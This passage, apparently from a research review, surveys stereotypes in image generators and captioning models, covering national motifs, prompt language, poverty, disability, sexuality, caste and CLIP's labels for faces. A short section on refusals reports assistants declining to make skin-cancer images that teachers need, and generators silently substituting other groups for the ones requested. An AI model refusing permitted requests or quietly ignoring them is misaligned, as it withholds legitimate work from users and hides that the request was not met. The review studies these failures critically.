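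Nigerian evaluators called only 3 percent of their pictures demeaning, about a twentieth of the Ugandan rate. This gap is not a reliable measure of how differently Gemini treats the two countries, because each country had only three or four evaluators and one person's outlook can move the figures a great deal. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one portrait demeaning that both men accepted. The group's agreement on whether pictures were stereotypical was −0.35, below the 0 expected by chance, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

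In discussion, evaluators raised points that their yes-or-no answers had not captured. Pictures of Irish birthday parties contained shamrocks, flags and leprechaun hats, which one evaluator described as "an Irish-themed birthday party". Irish people living abroad minded the repeated pints of Guinness more than those at home did, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced. Mexican evaluators traced the decorations in their pictures to the Pixar film *Coco*, and South Koreans saw the conventions of Korean television dramas in theirs. The Korean example, like the Swiss one, suggests that archetypes do not come only from outsiders, since a country's own exports and advertising can supply the motifs.

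The study draws on "thick evaluation", a method from Qadri and colleagues. They treat cultural representation as something that people interpret and dispute, so they record a community's discussion as well as its scores. This makes the results hard to compare between models or repeat at scale. An audit needs scores to show how widespread a pattern is, but researchers can't tell from scores why shamrocks at a birthday party annoy people.

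### What the language of the prompt changes

A user can also signal a culture by writing in its language. In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) prompted six models for 200 concepts, such as food and weddings, in ten languages. The prompts were either fully translated, in English with a nationality added, or in English followed by meaningless characters from another language. In a smaller test that included all three kinds, annotators chose the intended culture from five options 74.4 percent of the time, so even a few foreign letters may act as a cultural cue.

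The language of a prompt can also compete with its meaning. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, combined 171 cultural identities with 14 languages, so that a model might receive a Finnish prompt for a German person. They generated pictures with seven models and scored each one as

$$\mathrm{SoS}=\cos(m_c,e)-\cos(m_l,e)$$

Here e is the picture's vector, m_c is the average vector of all pictures whose prompts named that culture, and m_l is the average vector of all pictures from prompts in that language. For a Finnish prompt about Germans, the score is positive if the picture looks more like other pictures of Germans than like other pictures from Finnish prompts, and negative if the reverse is true.

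Six of the seven models had negative average scores, and in each of these the language strongly dominated for two to six languages. The exception, AltDiffusion, supports several languages, but so do two of the models with negative averages. On a sample of 450 pictures, the score matched the majority view of three annotators 74 percent of the time.

A negative score has two possible explanations. The model may associate Finnish with Finland, or it may process Finnish so badly that every Finnish prompt produces much the same picture. Holtermann and colleagues provide some evidence for the first explanation, since prompts in the languages with strong effects often produced cultural stereotypes. A user who asks for a foreigner in one of these languages may get a stereotyped local instead.

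Lyu and colleagues looked at values instead of appearance and found a much smaller effect. They gave six recent systems 960 everyday scenes, such as a family setting the rules for their home, and used several AI models to judge which of two opposing values each picture expressed. For hierarchy against equality, the score is

$$S=\frac{n_{\text{hierarchy}}-n_{\text{equality}}}{n_{\text{hierarchy}}+n_{\text{equality}}+n_{\text{both}}}$$

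where each n counts the pictures that express only that value, or both. Switching from English to Chinese changed no score by more than 0.09 on average. Setting an English prompt in China instead of the United States had a larger effect, raising the score for hierarchy by 0.31 and lowering the one for individualism by 0.22. Most systems still favoured the same side as before. Across languages and places, they tended to show equality, individual choice and enjoyment.

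These findings do not necessarily conflict. Faces and clothes could follow the prompt's language while the relations between people stay the same. The studies also tested different systems. Holtermann and colleagues used mostly older open models, some of which did not officially support languages other than English. Lyu and colleagues used newer ones, in some cases together with the software that rewrites prompts, which can itself introduce flattening. In their published examples, the English and Chinese versions look very similar.

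Some of the changes in values may themselves be cultural motifs. When Lyu and colleagues set one scene in China, a guest bowed slightly and offered something with both hands to an older host in a Zhongshan suit, a jacket associated with the Chinese republic. Under their method, this counts as a move towards hierarchy, but a Chinese viewer might see it as another stock image of China.

### Whether a country's name asks for something recognisable

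Someone who types "a birthday party in Ireland" instead of "a birthday party" presumably wants the picture to be recognizably Irish. On this view, shamrocks are a sensible response, much as a set designer might put a red telephone box in a play set in London.

The strength of this defence depends on why people name countries. If prompts without a country return American-looking scenes, a user in Kampala who wants an image of an ordinary local party has to add "in Uganda". That user is specifying a location, not asking for a national theme. A travel agent who does want a national theme could use the same words, and nothing in the prompt would distinguish the two requests.

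The defence is also weaker when the prompt gives more detail. A request for Kampala already rules out a village, and a request for a folk costume already names something distinctively Norwegian, yet the models still produced huts and a fjord. A scene can also be recognisable without a flag or a costume, since the language on a shop sign, a number plate or the plants in a garden could place it just as well. The trouble with local script that Seo and colleagues reported suggests that models might rely on cruder cues partly because they draw them more reliably.

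Still, a familiar motif may be a reasonable guess when the user wants one picture and gives no context, so a single shamrock is weak evidence of flattening. Running the same prompt repeatedly would show whether anything else ever appears, and adding "in an office" or "for a teenager" would show whether the shamrocks disappear. Some participants in *Back to the Communities* accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default. They objected to the default always being Western, and several wanted the system to offer a range of settings and let the user choose.

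## Depictions of poverty, illness, disability, sexuality and caste

Photographs of deaf people and lesbian couples are common, but few of their captions say that the people are deaf or lesbian. Pictures captioned with such words may come disproportionately from charity appeals, news reports, stock libraries and pornography, where the trait is the reason for the picture. A model trained on them could learn that deafness, poverty or homosexuality looks the way it does in those sources. Several studies have tested what models draw for prompts that mention such traits. Almost none could check the training data, so most proposed causes are inferences.

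### Poverty and aid

Stable Diffusion generated pictures of people with darker skin when prompted for "a white poor person". According to *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Bianchi and colleagues also found that the model linked certain groups with malnourishment and subordination.

Generated pictures of poor places show a similar pattern. For *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) generated more than 16,000 pictures on 160 topics with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, and several people labelled them. For places described as beautiful, rich or advanced, 99 percent of the pictures from both models showed Western settings. For places described as ugly, poor or underdeveloped, 37 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures showed African settings, 33 percent Western, 21 percent Middle Eastern and 8 percent Asian.

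The results for people look different. Stable Diffusion drew White people about 80 percent of the time for both flattering and unflattering descriptions, and FLUX.1 drew almost only White people. But the unflattering group combined "poor" with words such as "ignorant", so these averages don't isolate the effect of "poor".

Pictures of medical aid also divide roles by race, with a white helper and a Black sufferer. In 2023, Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse these roles by asking Midjourney for Black African doctors caring for white suffering children. Across several hundred pictures, the children were nearly always Black. Image generators often attach a description to the wrong person when a prompt describes two people, which could explain part of this failure. A fairer test would also include prompts for white doctors caring for Black children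 and compare the error rates.

A later commentary, *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024), shows an image Midjourney generated from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", in which the doctor is an elephant.

Aid organisations' own photographs are a likely source of these motifs. *Repositioning Global Health* describes pictures of malnourished children and ruined rural clinics as ubiquitous in campaign material, charity websites and research reports. Organisations also reuse pictures to represent places where they were not taken. In *Assembling a global health image*, a photographer recalls that a client used a picture from West Africa for a cause in East Africa, because "people can't really tell". Such a web page can give a crawler the wrong country for the picture. But Midjourney has not released its training data, and Alenichev and colleagues say only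 that such platforms presumably learned from photographers' work.

AI-generated pictures of suffering are now sold commercially. In *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, Benest (2025), who works for the International Broadcasting Trust, describes Alenichev's discovery of a vast collection for sale, including pictures of starving children and refugees. The sellers label the pictures as AI-generated, and Benest finds this open market more alarming because buyers know what they are getting.

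One argument for generated images is that they don't expose a real child. The photographer in *Assembling a global health image* also took a picture of a seriously ill girl of about three, who died soon afterwards, and the client kept using it in campaigns. A generated picture can still misrepresent the people it is meant to show.

### Disability and mental illness

In *"They only care to show us the wheelchair"* (2024), Mack and colleagues found that image generators oversimplify disabled people and often show them as helpless or in wheelchairs, according to *Imagining the Far East* (Lan, An and colleagues, 2025).

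Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, measured this default. They used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 to make 100 pictures each for "photo of a person with a disability" and for three specific prompts: a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They converted all 800 pictures into CLIP vectors and calculated how similar the general pictures were to each specific set. The score for category c is

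$$\Delta_c=s_c-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}s_{c'}$$

where s_c is the average similarity to that category and K is the number of categories. A positive score means that the general pictures look more like this category than like the others.

| Specific prompt | Similarity to the general pictures, SDXL | Similarity to the general pictures, DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.901 | 0.844 |
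| Blind | 0.808 | 0.800 |
| Deaf | 0.823 | 0.794 |

For SDXL, the score for mobility impairment is 0.901 − (0.808 + 0.823)/2, or about 0.086. For DALL·E 3 it is about 0.047, so its default was weaker. The wording may have raised both scores, since "a person with mobility impairment" is closer to "a person with a disability" than "a blind person" is. The researchers didn't count wheelchairs, but they cite an experiment on four models that found too many wheelchair users, along with too many elderly and sad people.

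A wheelchair is an easy way for a stock photographer or an image model to show disability at a glance. Pictures of conditions with no visible sign rely on mood instead. Tian and colleagues made another 600 pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorder or bipolar disorder. They asked BLIP about the mood of each picture and used a second program to classify its answers as positive, neutral or negative. The answers were negative for 99.3 percent of SDXL's pictures and 88.0 percent of DALL·E 3's.

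Three people then compared pairs of pictures, and their judgments differed from BLIP's. They chose DALL·E 3's picture as more negative in 66 of 93 comparisons, although the tendency was statistically significant for only one of them. The researchers think BLIP relied on faces, while people also noticed the dark rooms and lone figures in DALL·E 3's more detailed scenes. The human judgments did match BLIP's in one respect: the models drew mental disorders more negatively than physical and sensory disabilities. The three people chose the picture of a mental disorder as more negative in 46 of 48 comparisons for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3.

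Some gloom is reasonable in a picture of depression, but it is harder to justify in one of bipolar disorder or anxiety, since people with these conditions also shop, work and laugh. None of the three judges was disabled, so their choices are weak evidence of which pictures disabled people would find insulting.

Tian and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to diversify DALL·E 3's pictures may have exaggerated the stereotypes by adding detail. Their comparison of DALL·E 3 with SDXL can't establish that, because the two systems also differ in training data, design and handling of prompts. The researchers also conclude that DALL·E 3 drew physical and sensory disabilities more positively than SDXL did. However, BLIP classified the mood as negative in 62.7 percent of DALL·E 3's pictures, compared with 34.3 percent of SDXL's.

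### Same-sex couples

Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, in *Exclusive Flux*, cite research finding that image generators make disabled people look childlike and sexless. Their own study found the reverse problem in pictures of gay men. They wrote 30 prompts for "a photo taken with a Nikon Z9" of a romantic couple, changing one phrase at a time, and generated 160 pictures for each prompt. They sorted the people in the pictures by whether they looked male, female or non-binary. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The remaining pictures included someone who looked non-binary or did not show two people.

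| Couple requested | Two women | Two men | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| "romantic couple" | 3.1 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| "romantic couple at a Pride Parade" | 10.6 | 6.9 | 75.0 |
| "romantic same-sex couple" | 5.0 | 8.8 | 82.5 |
| "romantic LGBTQ+ couple" | 1.9 | 13.8 | 80.6 |
| "romantic queer couple" | 0.6 | 35.6 | 57.5 |
| "romantic couple of two male-presenting people" | 0.6 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
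| "romantic gay couple" | 0.0 | 79.4 | 17.5 |
| "romantic lesbian couple" | 74.4 | 0.0 | 24.4 |

The first row is hard to judge. Vonderhaar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what share of couples should be gay or lesbian, and 3 percent may be close to the real figure for some countries. The absence of male couples is stronger evidence of bias. Naming a nationality made almost no difference. Between 96 and 99 percent of couples were heterosexual for Spain, the Netherlands, the United States, Morocco and Japan.

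The later rows need no reference distribution, because the prompt states what the picture should show. The prompt "same-sex couple" produced a man and a woman four times out of five. The model did much better with "gay" and "lesbian", perhaps because these words are more common in captions than "same-sex" or "LGBTQ+". For "non-binary couple", 85.6 percent of the pictures showed a man and a woman. The people it drew who did look non-binary were nearly always masculine-looking and dressed in feminine clothes.

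Most of the pictures generated for prompts with "same-sex" were pornographic pictures of heterosexual couples. Using "same-gender" instead reduced the problem. Across both experiments, 54.4 percent of the men in gay couples were partly or fully nude, compared with 14.7 percent of the men in heterosexual couples.

Pornography in the training data would explain this well. The words "sex" and "gay" are common in its captions, and filters that drop captions about gay people in everyday life would increase pornography's share of the remaining data. But Vonderhaar and colleagues didn't test what caused the nudity, and FLUX.1's training data are not public. They also used Fluxmania V, a variant from the model-sharing site CivitAI, so the nudity may come from its maker's changes.

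### Sexualised and Westernised women

The audits of LAION-400M provide better evidence that web data is a source of sexualised pictures of women. Vonderhaar and colleagues also cite work that found sexualisation of women and girls in CLIP models.

Popular variants of Stable Diffusion may produce more stereotyped images than the original. In *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Models at Scale*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2023) tested some of the most downloaded variants on CivitAI. Two of them, ChilloutMix and Realistic Vision, showed the strongest stereotypes, especially about gender. The researchers suspect that the makers trained them on too many pictures of women in order to please users.

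Lan and colleagues asked 36 East Asian participants (20 Chinese, 9 Korean and 7 Japanese) to make pictures of "an attractive East Asian woman" with DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3, and then to explain what seemed biased in their own pictures. The participants found 43.7 percent of the 675 pictures satisfactory, but only 14.4 percent of those from Stable Diffusion.

The researchers sorted the complaints into 18 kinds and four broader patterns.

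| Pattern | Complaints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernisation | 144 | Heavy make-up, sharp cheekbones, a broad smile |
| Sexualisation and feminisation | 64 | Revealing clothes, flawless skin, a passive gaze |
| Overused or misused cultural symbols | 63 | A kimono in a park, Chinese dress on a Japanese woman |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes |

Some defaults were hard to override. One participant tried "plump", "chubby" and "80kg" but still got slim women. Another asked all three models for a middle-aged woman and got young women, some with a few wrinkles.

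The word "attractive" in the task probably led to more make-up and revealing clothes than "a woman at a bus stop" would have. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the models sexualise East Asian women more than other women. Revealing clothes accounted for only 15 of the 284 complaints.

Some of the participants' complaints about Westernisation point out errors, such as make-up that ordinary Koreans don't wear. Others, such as objections to tanned skin or to a face that looked Thai, partly reflect a local preference for fair skin. A developer who acted on every complaint would replace a Western ideal of beauty with an East Asian one, and darker-skinned East Asian women would still be missing. Lan and colleagues rightly call these biases "perceived", since the evidence is participants' complaints.

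### Religion

Religion produced the strongest stereotypes in Wang, Bian and colleagues' study, ahead of race and gender. The researchers took 4,123 prompts from collections of hateful and other toxic posts, removed the name of the target group, and checked which group the models drew. Prompts about violence often produced people who looked African, Latino or Muslim. The study shows that models reproduce these associations, but because the prompts came from people's insults, it does not show how often the associations would appear in ordinary use.

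Porikli and Porikli prompted image models for "a terrorist". Every picture showed a man, and 98 percent of Stable Diffusion's showed someone who looked Middle Eastern. For FLUX.1, the paper gives 67 percent in its table but more than 90 percent for both models in its text. These results are consistent with the finding that crime words in LAION-400M appeared disproportionately with images of Middle Eastern people, many of which were probably news photographs. Because appearance does not reliably indicate religion, the pictures cannot show whether the models associate terrorism with Islam, with a region or with both.

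About 83 percent of the pictures generated for neutral prompts about religion, such as "a place of worship", contained Christian symbols.

### Caste

Caste is a hereditary hierarchy in South Asia. Brahmins, traditionally priests, are at the top, and Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as "untouchable", are at the bottom. Caste isn't visible in a face, so an image model has to show it through clothes, work and surroundings.

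Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people from different castes with its pictures of "an Indian person", using 100 pictures per prompt. The pictures of higher castes were closest to this default. Pictures of Dalits showed markers of poverty, rural settings and, consistently, protests. News photography is a plausible source, because a newspaper has reason to write "Dalit" under a picture of a protest against caste violence, while hardly anyone would write it under a picture of a Dalit accountant at work. Ghosh compared generated pictures only with each other, so the study doesn't test this explanation.

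MIT Technology Review tested OpenAI's video generator Sora in 2025, and other writers have repeated some of its results. Ciacci, in *India ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta*, contrasts the light-skinned priests that Sora drew for "a Brahmin job" with its dark-skinned cleaners. According to *Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think*, three of the first ten pictures for "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals. Sora may have drawn the animals because it misread an unfamiliar word, as Stable Diffusion did with "banku", so the cleaners are better evidence of a learned stereotype.

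People rarely put a caste in a prompt, but they often use names, and many Indian surnames suggest a caste. For *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) chose 16 names: some associated with higher castes, some with lower castes, some ambiguous and some without a surname. In December 2025, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to show these people eating, studying, working, praying, living in a neighbourhood or living abroad. Each name appeared alone and with each of the other 15, which made 1,536 pictures.

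In one pair of images, a woman with a higher-caste name smiles on a clean street with flowers, while a person with a lower-caste name holds a broom on a dirty one. In the examples of two people praying together, the person with a Brahmin name or no surname leads. One picture of a cleaner includes a banner reading "Bhangi Colony", which names a Dalit community that the prompt had not mentioned. Hindu gods also appear unrequested in images of homes, schools and workplaces. The default religion therefore seems to depend on the setting, with churches for a generic prompt and Hindu images for an Indian one.

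The banner is hard to explain unless the model connected the name with a caste. The wider argument is less secure because Singh and colleagues interpreted the pictures themselves, knew which name had produced each one, and gave no counts. They read an upper-caste woman eating alone at home as a sign of ritual purity, but she could just as easily be alone by chance. There was only one picture for each combination of prompt and names, so a few striking pairs can't show a general pattern. Having people count the brooms, shops and laptops without knowing the names would be a much stronger test.

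Image generators may learn caste stereotypes from text rather than from pictures. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked to complete the sentence "The sewage cleaner is", often answered "Dalit". Text from the web evidently contains the same association. An image generator that includes a language model could therefore learn to depict Dalits with brooms without being trained on many such photographs.

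### Comparison with image search

Image generators can show a narrower range of places than people already see online. Porikli and Porikli collected 8,000 pictures from Google Image Search, using the same prompts that they gave to the two models. For places described in positive terms, both models drew Western places 99 percent of the time, whereas about 62 percent of Google's pictures were Western, 30 percent Asian and 8 percent Middle Eastern. But Google's shares add up to 100 percent, so hardly any of its beautiful or advanced places can have been in Africa.

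The researchers also report that race varied much less between positive and negative prompts in Google's results than in the generated pictures. One of the largest shifts was in Stable Diffusion's pictures of families, where white people made up 90 percent of those described in positive terms such as "loving" but 29 percent of those described in negative terms such as "divorced". Google's results, like the models' pictures, tended to show men for negative actions, traits and emotions. The paper gives few numbers for Google, so readers can't check the size of most of the differences between Google and the models.

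The comparison also doesn't measure bias amplification, because neither model learned from those 8,000 pictures, and Google ranks its results and may vary them deliberately. Google isn't a neutral standard either, since its pictures of occupations lean male. Both models are now old, so the results may not apply to recent ones.

Even if image search and image generators showed similar proportions of stereotyped pictures, they would affect users differently. A search for "a poor village" returns a page of pictures, with links that may show where and when they were taken. A generator may return a single picture with no source, and the user has no others to compare it with.

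### Refusals and ignored requests

Developers can prevent offensive pictures by making their systems refuse some requests. Tian and colleagues describe several ways DALL·E 3 does this, including lists of blocked words, classifiers that check the prompt and the finished picture, and a language model that declines sensitive requests. Lan and colleagues found in a preliminary test that when they used words such as "ugly" to describe a woman, the platforms they tested either refused or distorted her face or changed her clothes.

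*Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* tested four assistants by asking them for pictures of skin cancers. ChatGPT and Gemini made them, while Claude and Copilot declined, citing patient safety and the risk that people would diagnose themselves. That concern is reasonable because the quality of the pictures was inconsistent, but the refusals also affect teachers who need such pictures.

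If a system refuses requests because of words that describe a group, that group can appear less often in its pictures, or not at all. Suppose a system receives 100 requests for two men kissing and 100 for a man and a woman kissing, and refuses 50 of the first and 5 of the second. Male couples then make up 50 of the 145 pictures it returns, or 34 percent. An audit of only the returned pictures would miss the refusals. Comparing refusal rates for matched requests would reveal them, but none of the studies of disability, sexuality or caste described here measured those rates.

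A system can also leave a group out without openly refusing. Futurism's summary of a WIRED investigation, *OpenAI's Sora Has a Small Problem With Being Hugely Racist and Sexist*, reports that Sora sometimes ignored instructions to show certain groups. WIRED used 25 basic prompts, such as "a person walking", and the people in the videos were overwhelmingly young, slim and attractive. Another example is the heterosexual couples that Vonderhaar and colleagues got when they asked for same-sex couples. Someone making hundreds of pictures for a website may not notice a substituted couple, whereas an open refusal makes it clear that the request was not met.

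### Effects on viewers

Much of the concern about these images is about how they affect viewers. According to *AI-Generated Images of Substance Use and Recovery*, news outlets and public health bodies have begun to use image generators, which could spread stigma about addiction. *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?* raises the broader concern that, as such images circulate, they could entrench biases and shape how people see social groups.

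Neither study tested this worry on viewers. The closest evidence is Guilbeault and colleagues' search experiment, in which pictures strengthened gender associations more than text did. It used ordinary web pictures and measured beliefs about jobs, so it only indirectly supports claims about generated pictures of Dalits or wheelchair users. The effect could be weaker if viewers distrust pictures labelled as AI-generated, or stronger if they have never met anyone from the group and know little else about it. A direct test would show some people stereotyped generated pictures and others more varied ones, with and without an AI label, and then measure their beliefs about the group.

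## Stereotypes in machine-written descriptions of images

A captioning model can describe a real person incorrectly, for example by getting a doctor's gender wrong. An image generator can't make this kind of error because it invents the people it depicts. Captioning errors are especially serious for blind users, who can't check a caption against the photograph.

A machine-written caption for a photograph of a woman repairing a motorcycle beside a satay cart in Jakarta might call her a man, perhaps only because captions about motorcycles usually mention men. It might describe her hair where a man's caption would describe the repair, or add a loaded adjective such as "poor". It might also call the satay cart just "a food stand", much as models trained on English captions misidentified a tower in Tehran as one in Toronto.

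### Naming a gender from the surroundings

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a captioning model on pictures from COCO. They counted a picture as showing a woman if at least one caption said "woman" and none said "man", and did the reverse for men. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by about three to one. The table shows, in percent, how three versions of the model described new pictures.

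| Model | Women called men | Women described neutrally | Men called women | Men described neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 33.8 | 18.5 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Equalizer | 13.0 | 29.6 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

The ordinary model often relied on something other than the person when producing a gendered word. The researchers covered one small square of each picture at a time and recorded how far the probability of the word "man" or "woman" fell. The most influential point lay on the person in 42.8 percent of cases, compared with 21.3 percent for a point chosen at random. When they painted over the people, the model still used male words more than three times as often as female ones.

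Objects in a picture influenced whether the model used male or female words. Among captions about a person with a motorcycle, 81 percent of the model's used a male word, compared with 40 percent of those written by humans. Among captions about a person with an umbrella, 64 percent of the model's used a female word, compared with 40 percent of the human ones. In kitchens, however, the model underrepresented women. The pictures showed about 95 women for every 100 men, but the model's captions mentioned only 59 women for every 100 men. The model's general tendency to write "man" evidently outweighed any stereotypical link between women and kitchens.

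Captioning models learn some of their guesses about gender from the people who write their training captions. Burns and colleagues noticed that these writers called a snowboarder a man even when nothing visible confirmed it.

Training on equal numbers of men and women barely helped, perhaps because it left the links with particular objects in place. Equalizer, the researchers' own method, adds two penalties during training. The first applies to a copy of the picture, I′, with the person painted over:

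$$\left|P(\text{woman}\mid I')-P(\text{man}\mid I')\right|$$

This penalty disappears only when the model gives both words the same probability. The second penalty applies to the original picture and grows when the model is unsure which of the two words to use. With both penalties, the share of women described as men fell by more than half, and the model used neutral words such as "person" more often.

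### Stereotypes in the rest of the caption

A caption can name the right gender and still be stereotyped. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, therefore removed every gendered word from captions and trained a classifier to guess the pictured person's gender from what was left. "Holding an umbrella" in a white dress, for example, suggested a woman. Their score averages the classifier's confidence, counting wrong guesses as zero. Pure guessing gives 25 out of 100, since the classifier would be right half the time with 50 percent confidence. The amplification is the score for machine captions minus the score for human captions of the same pictures:

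$$\mathrm{LIC}=\mathrm{LIC}_M-\mathrm{LIC}_D$$

On a classifier-based measure of gender bias, human captions scored between 38 and 40, and captions from nine models scored between 43 and 51. All nine models therefore amplified gender bias, by 3.7 to 11.8 points. When the classifier used a different language model, however, the least biased captioner scored slightly below the human captions, so the finding that all nine amplified bias depends partly on the classifier's language model.

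Equalizer had the highest amplification of all. It made fewer gender errors than the same captioner without the two penalties (7.7 percent instead of 12.9), so an audit that checked only "man" and "woman" would have shown an improvement. But its amplification was higher, at 11.8 points instead of 7.2. Hirota and colleagues suggest that once the model has predicted a gender, it tends to add words associated with that gender, even for things that aren't in the picture.

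To find the source of the bias, the researchers painted over parts of the pictures. For OSCAR, one of the best captioners of the time, the score fell from 48.5 to 46.2 when they removed the object most closely tied to gender, and to 39.0 when they also removed the person. They conclude that the language part of the model produces much of the bias. But the rest of the scene was still visible, and a baseball field suggests a man even when the player and the bat are painted out. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman* (2025) also objects that the score can't identify where amplification comes from. A captioner might infer gender from a knife or add a knife after recognising the gender, and these errors need different corrections.

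### Skin tone and invented cultural labels

In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky estimate that COCO's human caption writers used a racial term for 0.03 percent of people who looked white and 0.54 percent of people who looked Black. Most of the six captioning models they tested never used racial terms. One model produced 14 captions with a racial or cultural label, and for 10 of these, no human caption of the same picture contained such a label. It described people watching a horse and carriage as "indians", and its caption for a picture of a farmers' market mentioned a Mexican restaurant.

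The same paper cites research in which blind and low-vision people wanted image descriptions to mention race in some contexts, so leaving it out is not automatically the better choice. A captioner that mentions race only for people who aren't white would give these readers that information unevenly.

To separate the effect of wording from differences between scenes, the team matched 876 pictures of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people by their surroundings. On these matched scenes, machine captions lacked some of the bias found in human captions. The team tested how well a program could use the captions to distinguish the two groups, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Using the meaning of whole sentences, the program scored 68.9 on human captions but only 52 to 56 on machine captions. Using individual words, it scored 61.8 on human captions and 63 to 68 on machine captions,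 a difference that chance could explain for most of the models. Human captions were also slightly more positive about lighter-skinned people, while machine captions mostly expressed little feeling.

Hirota and colleagues found the opposite for skin tone, with amplification of 4.5 to 8.6 points in all nine of their models. The choice of pictures may explain the disagreement, because theirs were unmatched and showed lighter-skinned people indoors more often. A captioner that describes rooms and streets in stock phrases would make skin tone easier to guess from its captions, even if it described lighter- and darker-skinned people in the same way.

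### CLIP's labels for faces

CLIP can choose the label that best matches an image from a list, but it doesn't write sentences. In *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's researchers gave it 10,000 face photographs and 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal" and three kinds of ape). The table shows the percentage of photographs to which CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label.

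| Group | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The non-human labels repeat one of the oldest racist insults. The crime labels are harder to interpret, because White people received them most often. Markedness may partly explain this. Captions rarely call anyone white, so CLIP may match "white man" to a white face less strongly than it matches "Black man" to a Black face, which would make it more likely to choose "criminal" for the white face. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, but they did show that the results depend heavily on the labels available. CLIP gave 29.5 percent of people aged 10 to 19 a crime or non-human label, but only 14.7 percent after the researchers added the label "child".

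The cut-off for accepting a label also matters. For photographs of members of the US Congress, a strict cut-off produced "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both genders. A looser one added "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Labels for hair, such as "blonde", were more common for women, so the level of detail was unequal even where every label was accurate.

Later models rarely repeat the ape labels. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the filtering benchmark, reports that its best models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1 percent of any group. The same models still labelled 20.7 percent of Black men, 19.3 percent of East Asian men and 17 percent of Southeast Asian men as women. The developers had blurred the faces in the training pictures, which may have contributed to the gender errors.

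### Larger datasets and the label "criminal"

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested whether more training data dilutes such associations. They compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on the two billion English image-text pairs of LAION-2B. The test used 597 photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, all with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. The models assigned each photograph either "human being" or one of seven insulting labels from OpenAI's test. The table gives the percentage of men labelled "criminal".

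| Model | Training data | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | LAION-400M | 89 | 84 | 63 | 42 |
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | LAION-2B | 49 | 38 | 27 | 10 |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | LAION-400M | 99 | 98 | 89 | 89 |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | LAION-2B | 80 | 51 | 33 | 10 |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | LAION-400M | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | LAION-2B | 77 | 71 | 61 | 29 |

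More data made the larger model much worse and both smaller ones better, so the paper's title describes only part of the result. The overall levels are also weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. A model that labels 89 percent of White men as criminals probably does so because "human being" is a poor match for the images, since few people write that phrase under a portrait. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that using a synonym could reverse the results, and that batch size and training length may have influenced them.

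The order of the groups is better evidence, because the photographs control for clothing, lighting and expression, and Black men had the highest rate and Asian men the lowest in all six rows. This fits the finding that LAION-400M's captions associate Black people with crime words disproportionately often.

### Data source, data size and model size

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) adds a comparison between LAION's data and the private collection that OpenAI used for CLIP. It measures the gap between two groups as the larger rate divided by the smaller, minus one. If a model labels 12 percent of one group and 8 percent of another as criminal, the gap is 0.5. The table gives the gaps for crime labels on FairFace, a collection of photographs that show only faces, and PATA, whose photographs include the surroundings. The figures for race are averages over all pairs of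 groups.

| Model | Training pairs | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenAI, 400 million | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| Small | LAION, 400 million | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Small | LAION, 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| Large | OpenAI, 400 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| Large | LAION, 400 million | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
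| Large | LAION, 2 billion | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

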